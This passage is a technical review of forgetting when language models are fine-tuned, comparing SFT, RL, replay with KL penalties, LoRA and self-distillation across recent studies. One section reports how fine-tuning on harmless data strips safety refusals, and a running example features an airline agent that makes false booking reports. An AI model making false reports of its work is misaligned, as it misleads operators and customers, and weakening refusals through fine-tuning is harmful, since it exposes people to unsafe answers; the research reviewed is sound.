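SFT pulls the model towards a label with a force of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that label. A label given 90% has a force of 0.1, and a label given 1% has a force of 0.99, about ten times as strong. All else being equal, the slope term is then about ten times as large, and the curvature term, which depends on the square of the gradient, is about a hundred times as large.

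A wrong label that contradicts something the model has learned well can therefore both teach the mistake and force a large change in weights that other answers depend on. This may partly explain why wrong labels in the replay store sped up forgetting in Kim and colleagues' image classifiers.

Correct labels can also have a low probability under the model. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on 19,000 correct maths solutions written by a larger model. They used the term "confident conflicts" for tokens to which the model gave a low probability while giving almost all the probability to another token. For example, a model that would write "ball" is trained to write "truncated icosahedron". When training ignored tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and uncertainty, forgetting almost disappeared on their tests.

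The full method keeps every token but multiplies each token's loss by the model's uncertainty at that point, scaled from 0 to 1. The table shows average scores on three general tests before and after training in a particular field.

| Model and field | Before | After SFT | After weighting by uncertainty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, maths | 81.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, maths | 84.8 | 81.6 | 83.7 |
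| GLM4-9B, maths | 76.6 | 70.6 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, medicine | 86.1 | 81.3 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, tool use | 81.1 | 74.8 | 77.5 |

The method scored within about a point of SFT in the field being trained. But more than half of the forgetting remained in two of the five rows, so confident conflicts are unlikely to be the whole cause. The general average is also based on few tests. Most of the drop in the first row comes from a Chinese test of what pronouns refer to, where the score fell from 85.2 to 74.5. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only 0.6.

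The damage probably depends more on the number of training steps than on very large gradients, which Diao and colleagues give as the cause. At a given label probability, confidence adds little to the size of a single gradient. Suppose the model gives the label 1%. If one rival token has the other 99%, the gradient over all the token scores is only about 1.4 times as large as it would be with 99 rivals at 1% each. But the label overtakes 99 equal rivals on the first step, while overtaking a single rival at 99% requires repeated steps to close a gap of 4.6 in the scores, and each step disturbs the shared weights again.

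Confident conflicts also include much of what the training is meant to teach. When the program dropped the 15% of tokens with the lowest uncertainty, Qwen3-4B's maths score fell from 68.3 before training to 65.6. Diao and colleagues warn that their method protects confident errors as well as confident knowledge, and that it is unsuited to correcting outdated facts. For example, it would suppress learning of the airline's new voucher rule because the old model was 90% sure of the old answer.

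Answers that the model wrote itself contain few confident conflicts. Diao and colleagues found that most tokens in these answers either had a high probability or came at points where the model was unsure. Training on a logged mistake in the model's own words may therefore do little harm to other abilities, even though it reinforces the mistake.

### Correct answers in the wrong style

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin et al., 2026) shows that even a preference for one wording can cause forgetting. In the paper's model, each right answer has several equally good forms, such as "4" and "four". The teacher is always right but uses some forms more often than others, and SFT trains in this preference along with the answer.

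Suppose a model can say yes in six ways and no in six ways. On an old question, it gives "no" a total probability of 60%, or 10% for each form, and spreads the other 40% across the six forms of "yes", so its top choice is a "no". If training on another task teaches the model to concentrate "yes" on one form, that form might reach 30% and become the top choice. The model would then answer yes, even though "no" still has the higher total probability.

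RL that rewards any correct form does not push the model towards preferring one of them. Liang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, SFT makes errors on the old task while RL makes none. The conditions are strict: the model has a single layer, answers with one token and starts with no preference among forms, and the reward is always accurate. SFT's errors also shrink towards zero if training continues long enough on unlimited data. The experiments are simulations of this small model, so they show that correct labels can cause forgetting, but not how much they cause in a real language model.

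### Where the damage sits

A language model has a row of weights, called an output embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. It scores each token by combining that token's row with its internal state. At each position in the training text, cross-entropy training pushes the target token's score up and every other token's score down in proportion to that token's probability. If the new data is in Korean, most English words never appear as targets, so training pushes their scores down slightly at every position and moves their output embeddings in much the same direction each time.

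Language models usually train with Adam, an algorithm that divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. Small but steady gradients, which would hardly matter under plain gradient descent, can therefore move weights almost as far as large ones. With the default settings, a weight with a steady gradient of 0.0000001 moves about 91% as far as one with a steady gradient of 0.001.

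Han, Song and Park (2026) tested whether this drift causes forgetting in *A Deafening Silence*. They trained six models of up to 1.4 billion weights on 40 million tokens of Korean, froze one group of weights at a time, and measured how much the loss rose on English and code. In five of the six models, freezing the output embeddings with the smallest gradients prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting without slowing the learning of Korean. Freezing a similar number of weights in the body of the network prevented 0.4% to 12%. The sixth and smallest model collapsed at its usual learning rate, but showed the same pattern at a lower one.

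The risk of forgetting depends on how much of the old vocabulary is rare in the new data, which an operator can count before training. Han and colleagues used English, code, maths and Korean text. They treated whichever one a model was training on as the new data, and counted the share of tokens in the other three that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in it. For a model with 410 million weights, that share was 34% when the new data was maths, 56% for code and 63% for Korean, and loss on the old data rose by an average of 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66 respectively. The count ranks datasets for one model but doesn't predict how much a different model will forget.

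When the new data uses familiar words, forgetting comes mainly from changes in other parts of the network. Han and colleagues also fine-tuned two of these models on Alpaca, a set of ordinary English instructions. Freezing all the output embeddings then prevented less than 3% of the forgetting. Freezing the feed-forward layers, which hold many of the network's other weights, prevented 28% of it in one model and 40% in the other, but the models also learned 6% and 4% less, respectively. Learning also depends on those weights, so an operator can't freeze them without losing some of it. A log of English customer chats probably resembles Alpaca more than it resembles Korean text, unless the service expands into a new language.

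### Erased or only masked?

A model that fails an old test may have lost the ability, or it may still have the ability and no longer use it. Ruscio and colleagues found a clear case of the latter. They trained three small models to label film reviews as positive or negative, then to label news by topic, and split the probability of the right old answer into two factors:

$$P(\text{right answer}) = P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{any old answer}) \times P(\text{any old answer})$$

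Suppose a model assigns a probability of 60% to "positive" and 30% to "negative" for a favorable review, and after training on news it assigns them 6% and 2%. "Positive" now has 75% of the two answers' combined probability, up from 67%, so the model has become slightly better at judging the review. But it will rarely give either answer, because their combined probability is only 8%.

In all 18 runs, the old answers lost probability to other tokens, and in 16 of them the model got better at choosing between the old answers. In the three Pythia-410M runs where the two tasks used different answer words, the model ended up getting none of the reviews right. But when choosing between only the two old answers, the same models were right 63%, 78% and 81% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

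Momentum, a running average of earlier gradients that Adam uses in each update, caused part of the drop in the old answers' probability. In the 13 runs that Ruscio and colleagues analysed step by step, the stored gradients moved probability away from the old answers overall, while the current gradient moved some of it back. Clearing the stored gradients partway through training lowered the final loss on the old task in all six runs where they tried it. For Pythia, though, most of that advantage disappeared when they compared the models at equal progress on the new task.

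*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples of other researchers recovering abilities that seemed lost. In 2024, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan did so by changing the prompt. They argue that a model infers its task from the prompt, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the new task. In 2025, Zheng and colleagues undid some forgetting, which they called spurious, by training briefly on a few old examples.

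Palit and colleagues showed that a model can partly recover forgotten facts without training on them again. They trained a model on facts about two groups of invented people, such as their home towns, drawing the answers for each group from a separate list. Then they trained it on new people whose answers all came from the second group's list. The model's recall of facts about the first group collapsed almost immediately, partly returned as training continued, and then slowly and permanently declined.

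Their explanation is that every new answer is on the second list, so training at first shifts the model's internal state towards that list for all similar questions, including those about the first group. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, this shift interferes, and further training reverses it. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact accumulate and cause the slow final decline. When the researchers subtracted the common shift, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

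They repeated the test with OLMo 2, an open model with a billion weights. After training on invented people with random answers, it recovered some of the old facts. It never recovered them after training on real products and their manufacturers, where the kind of product is a clue to the answer and the common shift stays useful. Customer requests also follow patterns, so an operator shouldn't count on forgotten abilities coming back by themselves. Even in the product test, removing the largest single direction of change from each weight matrix brought back most of the old facts, which shows that they were still in the model.

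Han and colleagues tried a similar repair after training on Korean, removing the shared drift in the output embeddings of absent tokens, but it recovered at most 4.6% of the forgetting. They think the other changes from training had come to compensate for the drift, so removing the drift alone no longer helped. The two studies differ in the data, the length of training and the weights they edited, and neither shows how much a typical fine-tuned model has really lost. The slow decline that Palit and colleagues found suggests that forgetting which starts as masking can become permanent if training continues.

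Fast relearning shows that an old ability was masked only if a model that never had the ability would take longer to learn it. In the two-weight example, one step on the old input at a learning rate of 1 restores the old answer from 0.5 to 1. But a model with weights $(0, 0)$, which never learned the old task, also gets from 0 to 1 in one such step. Recovery is more convincing evidence when a few examples restore answers to quite different requests, and more convincing still when a new prompt restores them without training. Even if the ability is only masked, users get wrong answers until someone finds such a prompt.

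### Safety training after harmless fine-tuning

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but a small amount of ordinary fine-tuning can undo much of that training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on harmless instructions from Alpaca. They also tested versions that had first received extra safety training on about 10,000 refusals. The table shows the percentage of harmful test requests that drew an answer a judge model rated unsafe.

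| Model | Before | 100 examples | 5,000 examples | 100 with LoRA | 5,000 with LoRA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama 3.1, extra safety training | 0.0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5, extra safety training | 0.0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

The full fine-tuning was fairly aggressive, with five passes over the examples at two and a half times the learning rate of the extra safety training. Llama's MMLU score also dropped from 68.6% to 55.0% after the same 100 examples, so some of its safety loss may reflect general damage to the model. But Qwen lost less than five points on MMLU and still gave unsafe answers to 64% of the harmful requests. LoRA did much better with 100 examples, but the protection weakened with 5,000, especially for Llama.

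One common explanation is that a few unusual examples have gradients that conflict with the safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this on Llama by choosing the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. When they chose examples by one measure of conflict, the rate of unsafe answers was 53%, compared with 76% for random examples. When they used another measure, the rate fell only to 67%, and for the version with extra safety training it rose from 63% to 71%. Conflict can make the damage worse, but damage can also occur without it. In the two-weight example, the old gradient was exactly zero, so there was no conflict to measure, but the step still halved the old answer.

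Guo and colleagues argue instead that the model still recognises harmful requests but no longer refuses them as a result. They read out the model's likely next words at each layer and found that refusal words still gained strength after fine-tuning, but compliance words gained more. Copying the final layer's internal state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 97% of the preference for refusing. That result is weak evidence of where the fault lies, because almost nothing happens between the final layer and the output, so copying that layer's state will nearly always copy the behaviour.

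The recovery tests are better evidence that much of the safety training survived. After the 100-example fine-tuning, training on ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to zero, and after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, 50 were enough. Without any further training, starting the reply with an apology such as "I'm sorry" cut the rate of unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% for the Llama model with extra safety training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% for a version with only 256 extra safety examples. However, an apology would also push the model towards refusing harmless requests, which the percentage of unsafe answers doesn't measure.

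A log from normal use is likely to contain few harmful requests, so few examples would reinforce refusal. Filtering by user satisfaction may worsen the problem, because it would reject many of the refusals and accept some of the unsafe answers. People tend to complain when the model refuses, and the LMSYS users who tried to break the model's safety rules praised it when it complied.

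## Choosing an update that keeps old abilities

The log does little to protect abilities that users rarely use, so the operator has to protect them through the training method. Some methods include the old behaviour in the loss, others limit how the weights can change, and the most disputed one changes whose answers the model trains on.

### Putting old behaviour back into the loss

Replay adds a second term to the loss:

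$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ covers the new examples, $L_{\text{replay}}$ covers old ones, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old ones count. In the earlier example of a model with two weights, one step on the new input halved the old answer. Adding the old input to the loss doesn't prevent this, because the old answer is still right before the first step, so the replay term's gradient is zero. From the second step on, the replay term moves the old answer back toward its correct value, and training settles at weights of $(1, -1)$, where both answers are right.

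*Forgetting in Language Models*, by Martin Marek and colleagues, compares two versions of the replay term. One is the ordinary next-token loss on old text. The other measures how far the model's predictions on that text have moved from those of a frozen copy saved before training:

$$L_{\text{replay}} = D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

If the frozen copy wrote the replay text, the KL penalty and the next-token loss have the same gradient on average, but the next-token loss gives a noisier one. Suppose the old model is evenly split between "refund" and "voucher" at some point in a sentence. Before training, the KL penalty has zero gradient there because the two models agree. The next-token loss on a sample containing "refund" has a gradient of size 0.5 that raises that word's logit, and only a sample containing "voucher" will cancel it.

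Operators who build on someone else's model seldom have its original training data, so Marek and colleagues had the model generate its own replay text. They trained a tiny model with two million weights to add, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, one task after another. Without replay, it lost each earlier skill. When a frozen copy of the model generated examples of the earlier tasks before each new one, the forgetting disappeared. They also trained a model with 205 million weights on web text and then on maths. There, the KL penalty led to the least forgetting of the methods they tried, whether the replay text was real or generated by the model.

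This kind of replay is harder with chat models, because developers train them to write replies, not prompts. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a document, and it produced text that resembled its pretraining data, including a report of a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. They fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge.

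Ordinary fine-tuning lowered those scores, and the KL penalty prevented almost all of the drop. The penalty worked equally well with text the model had written itself and with text from the public training data of another model, OLMo 3. Using the next-token loss on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than using no replay, probably because it trained the model to imitate another unfamiliar kind of text, whereas the KL penalty only discourages changes in the model's predictions on that text.

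Random documents probably contain few harmful requests, and these tests didn't measure refusals. An operator who wants to protect refusals should add harmful requests to the replay set and let the frozen copy answer them. A few may be enough, since Guo and colleagues needed only ten to fifty examples to restore refusals after fine-tuning. A KL penalty also preserves the frozen copy's mistakes. If the airline's agent already makes false booking reports, replaying its old behaviour will help preserve them.

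The KL penalty in many RL recipes looks similar but protects less, because it compares the two models only on the new requests. According to *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), such a penalty can prevent forgetting only if the new data is close enough to the old. The paper proves that the KL divergence on the old task, measured on text sampled from the old model, limits how much reward the model can lose on that task. Measuring this divergence requires the old requests, which an operator may have deleted for privacy reasons.

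Before models could generate their own replay data, researchers often tried to preserve old abilities by constraining the weights rather than the model's behaviour. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from 2017, estimates how much each weight matters to the old tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. It is now mainly of historical interest for language models, partly because weight changes predict forgetting rather poorly.

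### How much room the model has

Replay cannot help if the model lacks the capacity for both old and new abilities. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models store two to four bits per weight, which gives a model with six million weights a capacity of about 1.5 to 3 megabytes. They trained one such model on 20 tokens per weight and another on about 17,000, then fine-tuned both on Spanish with a KL penalty. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, while the heavily trained one got worse at English whenever it improved at Spanish. With a strong penalty, small or heavily trained models failed to learn enough Spanish even after 100 passes over the data.

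Developers often train small models on a great deal of text, sometimes up to 60,000 tokens per weight, because small models are cheap to run. The models that are easiest to fine-tune every night may therefore have the least spare capacity. A small model can still learn without forgetting, as Llama-3.2-1B did when it learned Verilog and kept its general scores. Most of the capacity experiments used models with fewer than 50 million weights and a single new task, so they don't show where the limit is for a model in commercial use.

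A lower learning rate also reduces forgetting but takes more computation. In Marek and colleagues' tests, cutting the rate to a tenth required about ten times as many steps to learn the same amount of Spanish, and below a certain point, cutting it further brought no more benefit. Replay, which mixes old text into each batch, removed most of this trade-off, so they could train at a high rate, finish sooner and still avoid most of the forgetting.

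### LoRA is not a guarantee

In the 205-million-weight model, Marek and colleagues found that LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. This is a counterexample to the usual view, which Biderman and colleagues used as the title of a 2024 paper, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. The result doesn't show that LoRA generally forgets more, because it comes from one small model and they used the same low learning rate for every method, although LoRA usually works best with a higher one.

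How hard the operator trains probably matters more than whether they use LoRA. In Guo and colleagues' safety tests, LoRA protected Llama's refusals well after training on 100 harmless examples, but much less well after 5,000. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) used LoRA to train Qwen3-0.6B on grade-school maths problems. A mild SFT run raised the maths score from 44.8% to 51.2% and left two general tests almost unchanged. A harsher run, with five passes and a high learning rate, lowered the maths score to 42.0% and the MMLU score from 43.6% to 36.4%. LoRA trains only a small set of added weights, but these can still change the model's behaviour a great deal. Its more dependable advantages are that it takes little compute and that the operator can delete the added weights.

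### Training on the model's own answers

Researchers have argued since 2025 that RL forgets less than SFT because the model trains on answers it wrote itself. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, with SFT in some runs and GRPO in others. The GRPO runs rewarded right answers and used no KL penalty. A run that learns more also tends to forget more, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method reached.

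RL improved on each new task while scores on six older benchmarks barely changed. SFT reached similar accuracy only by losing old abilities, most sharply in maths, where even small gains came with large drops in those abilities.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal start from the fact that a request often has several right answers. Suppose the old model gives one right answer 30% of the time, another 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. In the ideal case, RL removes the wrong answers and keeps the two right ones in their old proportions, 75% and 25%. The KL divergence of the new model from the old is then $\log(1/0.4)$, or about 0.92, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. A model that learns to copy a teacher who always writes the rarer answer is just as accurate, but its divergence is $\log(1/0.1)$, or about 2.30. They prove that, under idealised conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong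 reward ends at the solution with the smallest divergence.

They then tested whether this distance predicts forgetting. A small network that could already classify clothing learned to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct label for a picture of an even digit. The KL divergence between the old and new models on the digits predicted forgetting on the clothing task with an $R^2$ of 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect fit. None of the distances between the old and new weights exceeded 0.58, even one weighted by importance as in EWC. For the language models, the KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.71.

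The digit task also allowed a direct check, because Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal could calculate the correct labels closest to the old model's predictions. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model gave the same trade-off as RL between learning the new task and forgetting old ones. Both results suggest that the choice of labels matters more than the choice of algorithm.

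In another comparison on the chemistry task, one method trained the current model on its own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, and preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. A second method penalised wrong answers but took all its examples from other sources, and it caused about as much forgetting as SFT. An operator who filters a fresh log for correct answers and trains on them is using the first method, provided the filter is accurate.

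Chen, Razin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with more models in *Retaining by Doing* (ICML 2026). They trained Llama and Qwen models on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU), or Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The SFT answers came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows how many points each model gained on its training task and lost on average on other tests, including safety tests. A negative loss is an improvement.

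| Model and task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | RL gain | RL loss elsewhere |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

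In one extreme case, SFT on Countdown cut Llama's score on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary conversation, from 41.6 to zero, while RL left it at 42.0. A score of zero looks more like the model treating every prompt as a Countdown puzzle than like lost knowledge, so part of the loss may be masking.

RL can preserve old behaviour better than SFT, even though it concentrates probability on a few good answers, which might be expected to make it forget faster than SFT, which pushes the model to cover every answer in the data. Chen, Razin and colleagues studied this with simple bell curves. When the model was a single curve that had to move from an old position to a new one, RL forgot slightly more. When the model had two curves, one for old behaviour and one for new, RL moved the new curve to its target and left the old one nearly intact. SFT also drew probability away from the old curve, whose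 overlap with the old behaviour fell by 0.12. RL forgot as well if the target was far enough away. A large language model presumably resembles the two-curve case.

They also tested other explanations for RL's advantage. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Models trained with a simpler RL algorithm, which doesn't compare each answer with the rest of its group, learned less than those trained with GRPO but forgot just as little. That left the source of the answers as the main cause.

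Their support for KL divergence as a predictor is weaker. Across all their models, methods and tasks, KL divergence had a correlation of 0.52 with forgetting, so a straight-line fit has an $R^2$ of only 0.27. Pooling all these results may partly explain the weak correlation. SFT on Countdown gave a small Llama model a KL divergence of 1,255 and lowered its scores on other tasks by 24 points, while SFT on MMLU gave it a divergence of 48 and lowered its scores on other tasks by 29 points. An operator can probably use KL divergence to compare two updates on the same data, but not to set one limit for every kind of task.

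### A controlled test that found no advantage

SFT and RL differ in many ways, including the loss, the amount of information in each example and often the learning rate. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) tried to isolate the effect of who wrote the text. They used distillation, in which a small student model learns to match the next-token probabilities of a larger teacher. The runs differed only in whether the student or the teacher wrote the text on which the two models were compared.

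The source of the text made no consistent difference to forgetting. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the students' average score on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points. At 0.00005, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, regardless of who wrote the text. When Piskorz and colleagues tried a range of rates on Countdown, training on teacher-written text caused slightly less forgetting in nearly every comparison. The best accuracy on the new tasks was 72% with student-written text and 73% with teacher-written text.

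Training on student-written text did raise scores by 10 to 15 points on a harder version of Countdown, although further RL didn't reliably preserve the lead. It also made students less likely to copy the teacher's habits. When the teacher reasoned in Spanish, students in most settings switched to Spanish too, but those trained on their own text mostly stayed in English if the loss was the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. This loss penalises the student for words the teacher gives low probability, but doesn't require it to cover everything the teacher might write.

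These findings conflict less with the earlier ones than they appear to, because "on-policy" means different things in RL and distillation. RL reinforces the model's own answers, whereas in distillation the student may write the text but the teacher still provides the target for each next word. Both of Piskorz and colleagues' settings therefore train the student towards the same teacher. If forgetting depends on how far the labels are from the model's current behaviour, both settings should cause about the same amount of forgetting.

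The learning rate doesn't fully explain the earlier results either. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal varied it in their SFT runs and compared only the best trade-offs. Chen, Razin and colleagues trained their larger models at 0.000005, half the lower rate used in the distillation study, and Llama still lost up to 38.5 points with SFT. With smaller models, a lower rate did reduce forgetting, but SFT then fell short of the target accuracy even after ten passes. The distilled students didn't have this problem, perhaps because a teacher's full set of probabilities carries more information than a single right word. The students had at most 1.5 billion weights, and most of their answers were short, so the results could differ for larger models and longer tasks. For an operator, a lower learning rate is still the easiest thing to try first.

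Nie raises another doubt about simple laws of drift. A new copy of Qwen3-0.6B wrote its own answers and learned from continuations by its teacher, the badly trained maths model. The student ended up better than the teacher on all three tests. Both had drifted almost equally far from the original model (0.01092 for the student and 0.01093 for the teacher), but the student kept 95% of its general ability and the teacher 83%. However, the drift score compares the words in the models' outputs, so it is much cruder than a KL divergence and can miss differences in whether the answers are right.

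A rough limit on KL divergence can still help preserve old abilities. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) safety-trained a Mistral model and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion weights, then fine-tuned them on maths with gentle to aggressive settings. Safety and helpfulness both fell as the KL divergence grew, and helpfulness dropped sharply in every model at about 0.3 per token. Larger models declined less. In *RL's Razor*, by contrast, the trade-off between learning chemistry through SFT and keeping old abilities was the same for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights.

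Sabbaghi and colleagues also propose preparing a model before anyone fine-tunes it. Their method, FRPO, replaces the average reward in RL with

$$-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\lambda}\big]$$

This gives extra weight to the worst answers. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, a model that always earns 0.8 scores 0.8, while one that earns 1 on 85% of its answers and 0 on the rest scores 0.66, despite its higher average. The aim is a model whose reward doesn't collapse when later training slightly changes its behaviour. After fine-tuning on code, maths models prepared this way had 22% higher accuracy on a maths test than models prepared with GRPO. The method is more useful to whoever trains the starting model than to an operator already several rounds into a loop.

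### How old a log may be

Yesterday's log is much closer to the model's present behaviour than answers from an expert or a stronger model would be. Tonight's training starts from the weights that generated the log, unless the operator has released a new version since.

Chen, Razin and colleagues tested how recently the model must have generated the answers it trains on. In one version of SFT, the original model generated five answers to every request before training. Training then made two passes over the correct ones, and forgetting was severe. In another version, the current model generated new answers at the start of each pass. This version matched or beat the accuracy of SFT on answers from the 70-billion-weight model, with little or no forgetting. Both versions used the original model's answers for the first pass, so most of the extra forgetting in the first version probably came from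 training on the same answers again after the model had changed.

This suggests making one pass over each log and then collecting a new one. The test used batches of 64 or 128 examples and at least 10,000 requests per task, so a pass probably took a few hundred steps. Kongsilp's assistant took at most 40 steps a night, which is well under that limit for the day's own lessons. It is less clear whether the older, replayed examples also stayed under it.

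The important factor is how far the model has moved, which the operator can measure. If the old model gave the words of a logged answer an average probability of 0.8 and the current one gives them 0.4, the average force of SFT on those words has risen from 0.2 to 0.6. Training on the answer now pulls the model back towards the earlier version, which is useful if that version was better and harmful if it wasn't.

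All of these experiments used answers that a program had checked. A fresh log is on-policy even if it is full of mistakes, and the model will still learn those mistakes.

### Answering old requests again

An operator can also keep the old requests and discard the old answers. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this after each task in a sequence. The newest checkpoint answers a sample of earlier requests, a scorer ranks the new answers, and the best ones go into ordinary SFT alongside the next task's data.

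They tested the method on TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks that includes summarising meetings, completing code and simplifying German news. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. Replay was limited to 1% except in the last two rows. For on-policy replay, that limit meant 50 old examples among 5,000 new ones. The last column shows how much the score on each earlier task changed between the end of training on that task and the end of the sequence, averaged across those tasks.

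| Method | Final average score | Change on earlier tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| SFT without replay | 55.0 | −13.9 |
| Replay of the original answers | 62.6 | −4.3 |
| On-policy replay, scored by task rules | 65.5 | −2.3 |
| On-policy replay, scored by the model's confidence | 65.1 | −2.1 |
| Replay of the original answers, 10% | 66.1 | −1.4 |
| On-policy replay, scored by task rules, 10% | 65.9 | −0.7 |

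Replaying old examples in any form gave most of the benefit, and with a 10% budget the original answers gave a slightly higher final score than on-policy replay. On-policy replay is therefore most attractive when the operator can keep only a few old examples. The rule-based scorer also used the same measures as the final test, which may have favoured the method.

The new answers have to be good. When Chen, Zhu and colleagues replayed the lowest-scoring answers instead of the best, the performance drop on earlier tasks grew from 0.7 to 3.5 points, which was worse than with the original answers. Scoring answers by the model's own confidence worked acceptably on average, but it did poorly on one set of maths problems, where the model's wrong answers were fluent. The airline's agent would have the same problem, because it is confident in its false reports.

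Generating new answers to logged requests creates a problem that doesn't arise on TRACE, because the user's reaction to the old answer is weak evidence about the new one. A user's thanks for a refund in March doesn't show whether a different reply to the same request is right in June. The operator needs a way to score new answers without the user, ideally by verifying the outcome. For an agent, that requires a copy of the booking system in its original state. Without such a scoring method, it may be safer to replay old answers whose outcomes the operator has already checked.

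### Teaching an answer the model would not give

Training on the model's own answers cannot easily teach something the model rarely writes. The old model gave the airline's new voucher rule a probability of 2%. If it answers a refund request five times, there is a 10% chance that at least one answer follows the rule, and with 64 attempts the chance is still only 73%. Plain SFT on the correct answer would teach the rule, but it would push the model hard away from the answers it currently gives high probability.

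Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, offer a middle course called SDFT. The program puts an example of a good answer, $c$, into the model's prompt, and the model with this help acts as teacher to the same model without it. The student writes its own answer, and training reduces

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

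SDPO works in the same way, but uses a user's follow-up message in place of the example. A model that sees the example or message tends to express the new content in its own words, so the training target stays closer to its old behaviour. On a tool-use task, Qwen 2.5 7B solved 42% of the problems on its own and all of them with the example in view. With the example, its KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained on the examples with SFT. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues also taught one model science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn. With SDFT, the model kept each skill while it learned the next, whereas with SFT it began losing each skill as soon as training on the next one started.

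In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) use SDPO with other kinds of feedback, such as the error message from a failed program. This suits agents, whose logs contain many such messages. On a set of programming problems, Qwen3-8B scored 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. SDPO adds little computation because it only recalculates the probabilities of an answer the model has already written.

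A method that learns faster doesn't necessarily retain more. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared SDPO and GRPO by training a model on maths, science, tool use and coding in sequence. After the first stage, SDPO scored 56.4% on competition maths, against 44.7% for GRPO. By the end, SDPO's maths score had fallen to 34.4%, close to where it started, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before training. GRPO finished above its starting point in every category.

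The model wrote its own answers under both methods, which is further evidence that training on self-generated text isn't enough to keep old abilities. GRPO gives one reward for a whole answer, while SDPO gives every token its own target. If the SDPO teacher has developed an odd pattern, training reinforces it many times in each answer. The teacher is usually a running average of recent versions of the student, so the pattern can pass back and forth between them and grow stronger. With the fastest-changing teacher, all scores fell to near zero after the third stage.

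Freezing the teacher avoids this loop, but the teacher then falls behind the student. Wang, Zhao and colleagues got better results by updating the teacher every ten steps. In a run on maths alone, this gave an average of 71.8 over five tests, compared with 65.3 for a fast-moving teacher. Copying the student completely every ten steps gave 72.9, and a teacher that never changed gave 71.9. Because this comparison covered only one domain, it doesn't show that the fix would have prevented the model's failure in the four-task sequence.

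SDFT can also fail to learn a task that requires a large change, because it stays close to the old model. In Chen, Zhu and colleagues' test on TRACE, it lost only 1.0 point on earlier tasks, less than on-policy replay. But its final average was only 61.2, mainly because it scored 27.8 on summarising meetings, which required such a change. On-policy replay scored 63.8 on that task. The researchers used the same training settings for every method, so SDFT might do better with settings chosen for it.

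The operator can combine most of these methods, for instance by training once on a fresh log at a low learning rate, with a KL penalty on replayed requests.

| Choice | What it requires | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with a KL penalty | A frozen copy of the model and old or self-written text | Extra computation at each step | Small, heavily trained models; preserves old mistakes |
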